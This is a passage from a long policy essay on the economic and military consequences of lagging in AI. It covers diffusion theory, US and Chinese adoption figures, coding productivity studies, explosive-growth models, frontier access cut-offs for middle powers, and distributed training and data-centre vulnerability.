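| Targeting at the start of a war | Possibly a lot | Missiles already in place, how well the other side hides its forces |
| Drone warfare | Little by itself | Mass production, combat experience |
| Taking and holding territory | Little by itself | Troops, training, supplies |
| Disarming a nuclear power | Probably very little | Hidden weapons, decoys |

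Fearon illustrates the targeting case with a Chinese attack on Taiwan. American bases in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and AI that picked targets faster and more accurately would make those missiles more effective in the first days of a war. The United States could spread out and hide its forces, but that would take time. A one-sided advantage in cyber operations could be just as valuable if it disabled the enemy's communications during an attack. If both sides had that ability, neither could be sure its own systems would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

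For drones, numbers matter more than a lead in AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine against Russia both gained from adopting drones early and using them in battle, though neither country leads in AI models. Perez says the United States is still learning from Ukraine how to use AI in drone operations, even though American companies build the best models.

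Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more efficient. Making it more efficient depends on political and organisational reforms at least as much as on model quality. He also expects better surveillance and targeting to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground.

Goldstein and Salib expect that, if nuclear deterrence holds, the leader will gain most in places that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend. An American government that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of the United States but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

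## What a year's lag costs an economy

If two otherwise identical economies grow by 2 percent a year and one is a year behind the other, the lagging economy is only 2 percent smaller. Differences in how well companies use AI can easily create a larger gap between two countries, so at today's growth rates a year's lag in AI models need not cost an economy much. The lag would cost much more if AI made economies grow many times faster.

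### The theory that wide use decides who rises

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains power from a new technology more by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it. His theory covers general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and make other inventions more valuable. An older theory holds that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, called leading sectors.

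Ding tests the two theories on three industrial revolutions. He attributes Britain's lead in the first to the spread of machines across many trades, helped by mechanics' institutes that taught engineering in evening lectures. In the late 19th century, Germany had outstanding chemists and a celebrated chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts throughout its factories. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics, and under the leading-sector theory it should have overtaken the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which led to the productivity boom of the 1990s.

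The successful countries all had a broad supply of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to a particular business. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure". By this standard, he thinks the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI. He criticises American policymakers for concentrating on keeping inventions from China, and for turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. China's government talks more about adoption, but under Ding's theory that alone does not mean China will win.

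*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviewers' objections and a reply by Ding. Daniel Drezner points out that general-purpose technologies are easy to name in hindsight and hard to spot in advance. Ding answers that researchers can look for them in patents, by counting how many different fields use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also notes that the gains may come decades after the invention, which is further ahead than politicians plan. This makes the theory hard to use but doesn't disprove it.

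Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the more damaging objection that Ding does not specify beforehand which kinds of training work, and so risks calling a country's institutions effective simply because the technology spread there. They also ask what happens when a country depends on foreign suppliers. This matters for China, which is short of the chips it needs to run AI for a whole economy.

David Kang doubts the Japanese case. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the American output per person to match the American economy. China has four times as many people, so it needs only a quarter of the American output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and cites Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. On Ding's figures, Japan at its peak had 71 percent of American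 GDP and 85 percent of American GDP per person, for a score of 0.60 against 1 for the United States. China has about 65 percent of American GDP spread over four times as many people, for a score of 0.11. But few strategists would say that Japan in the early 1990s was over five times as strong, relative to the United States, as China is now. The measure probably gives size too little weight, so Kang's objection still partly holds.

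### How the two countries try to spread AI

Kahl and Mitre reach a similar conclusion to Ding's about what matters, but they are less confident about the United States. They describe five AI races and think the United States may be narrowly ahead in innovation but is in a much weaker position in the other four, including the race to bring AI into the economy. American companies excel at software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is building "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. The Chinese government also sees automation as a remedy for an ageing workforce, whereas many Americans fear losing their jobs to it. Kahl and Mitre therefore want tax credits for AI in manufacturing and far more retraining.

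China's State Council included targets for AI adoption in its AI Plus programme, which it set out in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The programme aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. CSET has translated a related plan for industry, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, under which the government will select 1,000 companies as benchmarks for others.

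According to *Intelligent everything*, an analysis by Australia's United States Studies Centre, AI Plus gives no guidance on how to measure penetration and lets regions and institutions proceed according to their own conditions. A tight deadline and a vague target may get many projects started, but they also let officials report success by counting new phones with AI features, whether or not anyone works better because of them. *Intelligent everything* rates China's record with ten-year plans as good but uneven. Made in China 2025 succeeded in electric vehicles and renewable power but had mixed results in aircraft and chips.

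Cheap open-weight models suit a strategy of wide use, because a company can build them into its products without paying the developer for each answer. Kahl's essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) describes the difference between the best Chinese and American models as already marginal for drafting text, translation, routine code and customer service. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" outcome, in which American companies lead in advanced AI services while Chinese ones spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories.

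Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) reported in September that the top six models on one global usage ranking were all Chinese. But such a ranking does not show who earns the most from AI, since heavy use of a cheap model brings in little money.

China is less able to export data centres than AI models, because each data centre built abroad uses chips that are scarce at home, while Chinese developers can give a model away to everyone at once. Kahl and Mitre nevertheless see an opening for China's "good enough" systems and subsidised infrastructure in Africa, Asia and Latin America, because American companies follow the market and invest mainly in wealthy partner countries. Washington wants its allies to adopt American technology from chips to models, though a country can also run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips. Kahl and Mitre would add public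 financing to reach poorer customers.

### Measured use

China's official count of generative AI users, published by the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, has risen quickly. Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* gives 515 million for June 2025, Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) gives 602 million for that December, and Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) gives more than 700 million for June 2026.

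Microsoft estimates AI adoption in many countries from anonymous usage data from more than a billion Windows devices, adjusted for other devices. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports Microsoft's only figures here that cover both countries. The later American figures come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) and *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* and, for the second quarter of 2026, from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

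| Period | China, official (whole population) | China, Microsoft (working age) | United States, Microsoft (working age) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 36.5% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| End of 2025 | 42.8% | – | about 28% |
| First quarter of 2026 | – | – | 31.3% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | over 50% | – | 33.0% |

The last row does not show that China has overtaken the United States. For the first half of 2025, the official Chinese rate was more than twice Microsoft's rate for China. China has a little under a billion people of working age, so Microsoft's rate implies about 150 million users, while the official count is 515 million. Different age ranges cannot explain so large a difference.

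Microsoft's figure probably misses many Chinese users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that its coverage of parts of China is limited and that it leaves out AI built into other software, such as office programs. The official count may be too high if it includes people who have tried a chatbot only a few times. The United States was well ahead in 2025 on the one measure that covers both countries, but the Chinese figure is too uncertain to confirm that lead.

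Even a perfect count of users would be weak evidence of productivity. In the Chinese survey, 76 percent of users asked AI questions, but only 38 percent used it to process text. Wang (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, adds that use of AI office tools more than doubled in a year, which is closer to the kind of diffusion Ding has in mind. The United States builds the leading models but ranks only 21st in Microsoft's table of adoption. Microsoft sells AI and would like that rank to rise, but it has no obvious reason to understate American use.

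Adoption can also be shallow among highly educated people. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March and found that 81 percent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 percent had adopted agents that write and run code for them.

### From faster coding to finished software

Software is the best place to see how much of AI's ability turns into output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave a record of each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer developers had such tools.

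The study covered three kinds of coding tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

| Output compared with no AI | Autocomplete only | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
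| Projects worked on | – | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, the stages where people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to ship. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous one, X, with human effort, H:

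Y = (aX^ρ + (1 − a)H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here a is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The three economists estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, doubling X while human effort stays fixed raises output by 21 percent. Increasing X tenfold raises it by 26 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code would add almost nothing more.

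The shortfall continues after release. More new apps appeared in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

These results suggest that a lag in AI tools reduces the number of finished products much less than it reduces raw output. On the figures in the table, a developer who still had only autocomplete would make half as many commits as one with all three kinds of tool, but only about 15 percent fewer releases. GitHub launched its autocomplete tool in June 2022, so this comparison reflects a lag of several years rather than one. A follower could make up the difference by reviewing and testing software more efficiently than the leader does.

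If AI added one percentage point a year to growth, a country that started a year late would end up about 1 percent poorer than its rival.

The research does not show that the cost will stay this low. Demirer and colleagues compared developers rather than countries, could measure quality only indirectly, and had no data on software that companies write for their own use. Other studies of coding agents disagree about the size of the gains, and in one experiment the agents slowed experienced developers by 19 percent. Above all, the weak links are human tasks that better AI may take over. An agent that can review code reliably would remove a bottleneck, and whoever had it first might gain much more than 30 percent. App store data also do not show whether AI companies' lead in their own research is compounding.

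### When a year would be worth far more

Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year for the world economy. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. The cost of a year's lag depends heavily on the growth rate. If the leader's economy grows by a fraction g each year and the follower takes the same path a year later, the follower's output is 1/(1 + g) of the leader's.

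| Growth of the leader's economy | Output of a follower one year behind |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | 98% of the leader's |
| 30% a year | 77% |
| Doubling every year | 50% |
| Doubling every month | 0.02% |

The table assumes that a country one year behind in AI is also one year behind in its whole economy, which means its companies adopt AI as quickly as the leader's do. Even if output doubled every year, the follower would have half the leader's output, which is a serious handicap but would not make it irrelevant.

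Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leader could go on to produce nearly everything. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, and it calls the essay speculative. The argument assumes that AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output directly into more labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. In Forethought's simplest model,

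Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so larger economies grow faster. Take two economies that start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger one's share has risen to 86 percent. The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger, always the same number of years behind. Its lag never grows, but the lag costs it more and more.

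Trade changes the result because other countries that traded freely with one another would grow as a single large economy, and the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise this above half, and points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 to about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

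The leader would also have to be willing to do without some foreign goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, and a sudden break in trade might temporarily cut output to a third of its previous level. Forethought argues that a country whose economy doubled every year might accept this loss, or might avoid the worst of it by separating from its rivals gradually.

### What could stop a country from outgrowing the world

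Forethought regards copying as the strongest objection to its argument that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. In the 20th century, Japan, South Korea and China grew faster than the United States because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. To prevent such copying, the leader would need to stop its companies from selling their best AI and machines abroad, even though the sales would make the country richer.

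Neither the United States nor China consistently keeps its AI technology from other countries. China gives away many of its best models, and American companies sell access to theirs around the world. The main exceptions are export controls on chips and decisions to withhold some models. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. It thinks the most likely case is a group of allies shutting out authoritarian rivals.

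Physical production is another bottleneck. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States. Forethought gives the example of an American AI that tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. The robots would be in Germany, where German companies could study them and the German government could tax them. American companies might still keep much of the profit, especially if only one of them had the best AI and could charge what it liked.

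The effect of a year's lag also depends on how fast the leader can build machines and factories. Forethought estimates that these might double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. It calculates that a single company with $1 trillion of equipment would have to double it every month for nine months to exceed the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought thought this unlikely, but later added that it had become more plausible if AI first improved itself very quickly.

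Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth so much. The weak links in software are one reason for doubt. If people still had to do a small but essential part of the work, their time would limit the whole economy, however cheap the rest became. Explosive growth requires AI and robots to take over nearly all essential tasks, including slow ones such as testing a drug or building a power station.

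A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues, to the contrary, that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Once AI systems had replaced human researchers, few people would be left to leak secrets or be recruited as spies. Rivals could still learn something from products on sale, but human engineers would need months to take them apart and copy them, and by then the leader would have moved on. This is persuasive if the followers have no comparable AI, but AI that is only slightly older could speed up their copying too.

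Countries that industrialise late can fall further behind or close much of the gap. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Japan also industrialised late, yet by the early 1990s its income per person had reached about 85 percent of the American level. A country with capable engineers, good institutions and access to foreign technology can recover from a late start, but a leading country determined to keep its advantage could try to deny it that access.

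A country that had outgrown the others might eventually lose its lead, because its growth would slow as it approached the limits of technology and the others could then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leading country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

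## What lagging means for countries without a frontier developer

Only the United States and China have companies at or near the frontier. Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, counts 193 countries without one. These countries can still use models built elsewhere, so a country's real lag is roughly the shortest of three delays: how long American developers make the country wait for their newest models, how far the best open-weight model trails the frontier, and how far the country's own developers trail it.

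Until recently the first delay was usually close to zero, because American developers sold their models to almost anyone who could pay. A country that lost this access could fall back on open-weight models, which were about six months behind the frontier in mid-2026. Open models limit how far behind a country can fall, if someone keeps publishing them and the country has enough chips to run them.

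### How a country loses access

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

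The government lifted the order 18 days later, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions, and that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

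The immediate loss was small. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, stayed available, so both foreign and American customers were left with models about two months behind.

Selective releases add to other countries' disadvantage. Anthropic's first list of partners for Mythos Preview in April included no foreign companies or governments, and Leicht writes that Washington intervened when Anthropic wanted to add more partners. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request. A new executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

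In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects such rationing to become normal because developers want to prevent misuse and distillation and are short of compute. Another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing, but every answer from a frontier model uses chips that could be serving someone else. A foreign buyer therefore has less influence over an AI company than over an ordinary software company.

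Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), points to a commercial pressure against long, general bans. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, and the companies building American data centres are counting on customers around the world, so such bans would cost American companies a lot of money. Restrictions on a few especially dangerous abilities would cost them much less and could last longer.

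### The main options

| Option | Main cost | Delay | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to American models | Fees for every use | None to several months | Washington and a few companies |
| Run open-weight models | Chips and electricity | About six months | Foreign chips, mostly Chinese developers |
| Build a national model a step behind | Billions of dollars | So far longer than China's | Foreign chips and often foreign investors |
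| Build a frontier model with other countries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | At least two years before the first one | Foreign chips, partners that might leave |
| Trade supplies for guaranteed access | Possible American retaliation | None, if the deal holds | The United States keeping its word |

Most governments combine domestic AI development with foreign technology. According to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, India's $1.1 billion AI programme supports a national model by the start-up Sarvam, while government services still run on Amazon's cloud. Indonesia built Sahabat-AI with help from Google, Nvidia and Alibaba.

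### Whether a two-month lag compounds

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, assumes that AI will keep improving quickly and transform the economy. By late May, a few American companies had a two-month head start with the most capable model. He argues that if every new model reached other countries two months late, the effects could quickly compound. In an interview with Reed (2026), he described how a company with the better model designs a better product, tests it, feeds the results back into the model and improves the product again. Its foreign competitor goes through the same cycle, but always a few months later.

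If one economy stays a fixed time behind the leader's, the percentage gap between them stays the same as long as the growth rate is constant. By the same calculation as for a year's lag, an economy two months behind is 0.3 percent smaller than the leader's at 2 percent growth, 4 percent smaller at 30 percent growth and 11 percent smaller if output doubles every year. The percentage gap widens only if growth speeds up or the leader gains something that the follower can't get later. Leicht gives the example of patents, which an American company could register before its European competitor's AI made the same discovery.

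He accepts that a few months may matter little for research and development in the near term, since a new product might take 24 months to come off the production line anyway. His argument is more convincing for direct contests, such as cyber defence and financial trading. A bank's defences have to withstand whatever model the attacker is using, so a model that was good enough last month may not be today.

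Leicht also doubts that fast followers, developers that stay a few months behind the frontier, will last. They have less money for chips as costs rise, and Chinese companies seem to be giving up on open release. Leicht adds in *The Moonshot* (2026) that restricted releases leave followers less to copy.

The evidence on open release is mixed. Tunguz's *The Great Segmentation* reports that in August Z.ai published a smaller model under a permissive licence, but two days later made its flagship subject to a review tied to the host's revenue. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, models that a country had already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall another month behind the frontier every month, and further if the frontier sped up.

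### The case for models that are good enough

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that most organisations can manage with a model that is six months old. Their example is a tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can compare returns and pick out suspicious ones. Having to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal slows the authority down, and a newer model would help only a little with that.

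American hospitals also found it easier to buy technology than to reorganise work around it. From 2009, the government spent $27 billion on digitising medical records, yet more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day completing them.

Open models are often cheaper than closed ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5, which costs $1.15 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of output, with Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $25. The difference in cost per finished task can be much smaller, because some models use many more tokens than others, as Kimi K3's high running costs showed. Even a country that never uses open models benefits from them, because they limit what American companies can charge.

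A reader of their essay, who had co-written an earlier proposal for a European AI laboratory, objected that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 found a shorter lag, which doesn't support the idea of a steadily growing gap.

The tax example has a different weakness because fraudsters can use AI too. If they have a newer model than the tax authority, they may learn to write returns that the authority's software doesn't flag. A lag of some months is therefore acceptable for most work with a fixed standard, such as translating or summarising documents, but riskier where someone is trying to evade the system. A government could use cheap open models for most tasks, so it would need to bargain for much less frontier access to cover the rest.

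Leicht and Ball (2026) agree in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers (wealthy or influential states such as the UK and Japan) can compete and even lead in adoption. But they mean adoption of frontier AI, so this strategy still depends on access to frontier models.

### What an independent model would cost

Garicano and Saa-Requejo want middle powers to pay for a shared open-weight model one or two tiers behind the frontier, as protection in case American companies ration access or one company comes to dominate the market. They think the model is probably affordable but don't give a budget.

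Leicht thinks such a model would solve the wrong problem. If the United States restricts access to frontier models and having them matters, a second-rate model won't be enough. If access stays open, countries are better off importing American models and spending the money on using them well.

The June order lasted 18 days. A model a few months behind the frontier could keep hospitals and ministries running through a longer interruption. But any country with enough chips can already get that protection from a Chinese open-weight model. Paying to develop a new model makes sense mainly if Chinese developers stop releasing open weights, or if governments don't trust Chinese models with sensitive work.

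Leicht estimates that countries wanting real independence would need to spend $500 billion over four years on a joint frontier developer. More than half would go on about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Three million is about half the number of chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Staff would cost $65 billion, including pay packages large enough to attract researchers from American companies. Another $80 billion would go on energy subsidies, payments to host regions and other measures to keep the support of voters and industries. Leicht says his figures for chips and data centres could be far off.

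If all went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. He told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price.

Washington could stop the project by refusing to let Nvidia sell it chips. It could also block access to the American coding agents that the project's engineers would need until they had built their own. Leicht suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold EUV machines and other supplies in response, but its members would then have less leverage to secure access to American models.

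He considers the European Union, Canada and Australia the most likely founders, and doubts that South Korea, Japan or the UK would reliably join. He also expects no government will pay for the project. guywj warns in *The Future's Not Set* that such a high price could become an excuse for doing nothing.

### Trading supplies for guaranteed access

Forethought advises middle powers to bargain for access to frontier models rather than build their own. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory to stay ahead of China. In return for supplying them, it says, middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and on comparable access for their armed forces. They should also invest in AI companies, host data centres, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive.

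Access to frontier AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous, since most of the factories and workers that AI needs are outside the United States. If competition between AI companies keeps prices low, much of the gain should go to the businesses that use AI.

Middle powers would also need a way to respond if Washington broke the deal. Forethought proposes that they be ready to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead, if China offered them its best AI. Later they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. Forethought admits that threatening to supply China is far outside what politicians would consider today.

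The threat also works too slowly. The United States cut off Fable 5 in an evening, but TSMC could keep making chips for years with the EUV machines it already has. Taiwan and South Korea could do damage sooner by withholding chips and memory, but both rely on American military protection. China is short of chips itself and could not soon serve all the countries that switched to its side. Threatening to withhold supplies is therefore more useful for negotiating a long-term agreement than for reversing a sudden cut-off.

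If the United States pulls far ahead anyway, Forethought's second plan is for US allies to demand that any American superintelligence refuse to attack or coerce them. To be reliable, this refusal would have to survive retraining, new laws and any attempt to replace the system. The United States would therefore have to permanently give up control over its own AI, which Forethought says could amount to "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off".

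A Forethought writer, who lives in the UK and admits to bias, also discusses whether stronger middle powers would be good for everyone else. The world would depend less on the health of American democracy, but a larger number of powerful states could also mean more wars and more pressure to race.

### The European Union's position

The EU is trying several of these options at once. It has 19 publicly supported AI data centres, and on 30 July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU is offering €10 billion and hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. Only about €1 billion was committed at the time, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026).

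At the minimum size, the seven sites would together hold 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The full €30 billion, about $34 billion, would cover less than a year of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its recent rate. The chips would still be American, and electricity in Europe can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

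The EU's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung that included Nvidia, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. McNeil writes that Mistral's chatbot has not kept pace with those of American companies or Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.

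Mistral's compute is small by American standards. CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs* describes a 44-megawatt site near Paris, while Meta is planning a five-gigawatt cluster, more than 100 times as large. Mistral aims for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027 and up to one gigawatt by 2030.

In August Mistral AI began to offer a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, alongside its own. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says that customers can run it on Mistral's servers under the same regional controls as Mistral's models. A European company can keep its data in Europe while using a Chinese model on American chips. Neither the Chinese nor the American government can switch off a copy already running there, but Mistral still needs Nvidia's chips to expand and Z.ai's next release to keep up.

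The European Commission has also proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act to expand European capacity and reduce dependence on foreign providers. The five largest cloud companies in the EU are all American, and a Commission report in June warned that relying on them could endanger the continuity of critical services. Several European groups support the proposal, but critics, most of them foreign, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Leicht warns that rules favouring local suppliers can backfire, because companies that have to use weaker AI become less competitive and need protection themselves, so the protected part of the economy keeps growing.

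European companies can normally use most new American models as soon as they go on general sale. If they lost one company's newest model, as in June, they would fall back a few months at most. If they lost all American models, switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 would put them about six months behind on mid-2026 figures, but few of them could use it at first because European data centres have too little capacity. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) puts Mistral's new site for serving users at 10 megawatts. That is enough for only about 3,000 chips of the kind in its larger data centre. As long as good open-weight models remain available, more European data centres would therefore soften a complete cut-off more than a better European model would.

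## Whether spreading out data centres protects them from attack

Data centres that protect a country against a foreign cut-off are also large, fixed targets. Spreading the same chips over many sites makes them harder to destroy. This works well for running AI models and, with newer methods, fairly well for training them. It does much less to protect the chip factories and power supplies that a country would need to recover from an attack.

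### How several sites can train one model

Inside a data centre, thousands of chips train a single model together, exchanging results many times a second. Long-distance links are too slow for that traffic, so a developer using several sites puts a full copy of the model at each one. The developer trains each copy on different text and then combines the resulting changes to the model.

This sets a minimum size for a site. A model in training typically takes up about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips also store the values they use to adjust the weights. A model with one trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes, the memory of more than 110 Nvidia H200 chips. A site would need many more chips to process its share of the training text in a reasonable time.

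The amount of data that sites must exchange is a bigger problem than the distance between them, since light crosses 3,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 15 milliseconds. At two bytes each, one trillion weights come to 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying one trillion bits a second needs 16 seconds to send. If the sites exchanged all their weights after every adjustment, and each adjustment took ten seconds of work, their chips would be idle about 60 percent of the time. If they exchanged weights only once every 500 adjustments, they would wait 16 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of work, and the chips would be idle about 0.3 percent of the time.

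When sites rarely exchange updates, their copies of the model drift apart because they learn from different text. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that limits the damage. All sites start with the same weights and adjust them independently several hundred times. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites average these changes, add some of the momentum from earlier rounds and apply the result to the shared starting weights. The next round begins from the updated weights.

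In the original experiments, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and still produced a model of about the same quality. The largest of those models had only 400 million weights, but later tests with up to ten billion weights suggested that the method works better as models grow. A newer version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts while the chips continue training, and uses four bits per weight instead of 16. In the example above, this would cut the transfer from 16 seconds to four, and the chips would hardly have to wait.

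### How far companies have spread training

Google trained the first Gemini Ultra model in several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. Microsoft has since linked a site in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta, about 1,000 kilometres away, so that both can work on the same training run. Companies spread out training mainly to get enough electricity rather than to defend against attack, because it is easier to find one gigawatt of spare power in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one.

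Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a developer could spread a ten-gigawatt training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart without adding much to its cost or duration. Such a network would still consist of large data centres joined by expensive private links. Training on scattered machines over the ordinary internet is much further behind. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with ten billion weights on machines across three continents. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind were about a thousandth of the size of frontier runs. These internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in another five years.

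How much protection a training run gains from using several sites depends on the training method. Google's sites combined their results at every step, so losing any one would interrupt the whole run until engineers had rearranged it. With a method like DiLoCo, the remaining sites can continue from the last shared weights, and the project loses only the training done at the missing site since those weights were shared. A developer that spreads its training to find electricity may therefore gain little protection unless it also changes its training method.

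### Why running models spreads more easily

Running a finished model needs almost no communication between sites. One rack of servers can usually hold a complete copy, and each copy works independently. Only questions and answers travel between users and the site, and they are tiny compared with the model's weights. A company can put copies in hundreds of places and, if one site fails, redirect its users' requests to other sites that have spare chips.

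Some model development is just as easy to divide between sites. When a developer trains a model by rewarding correct solutions, the model first has to produce many attempts. Any site with a recent copy of the model can generate these and send back the text. Experiments can also run separately, since each usually fits in a single data centre. An attack on a company's largest site could therefore stop its largest training run while most of its services and much of its research continued.

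### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran's drone strikes in 2026 showed how far keeping copies in several places protects a cloud service in war. In early March, days after the United States and Israel began their campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Drones disrupted the Bahrain sites again later that month, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The article also cites Reuters as calling the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre.

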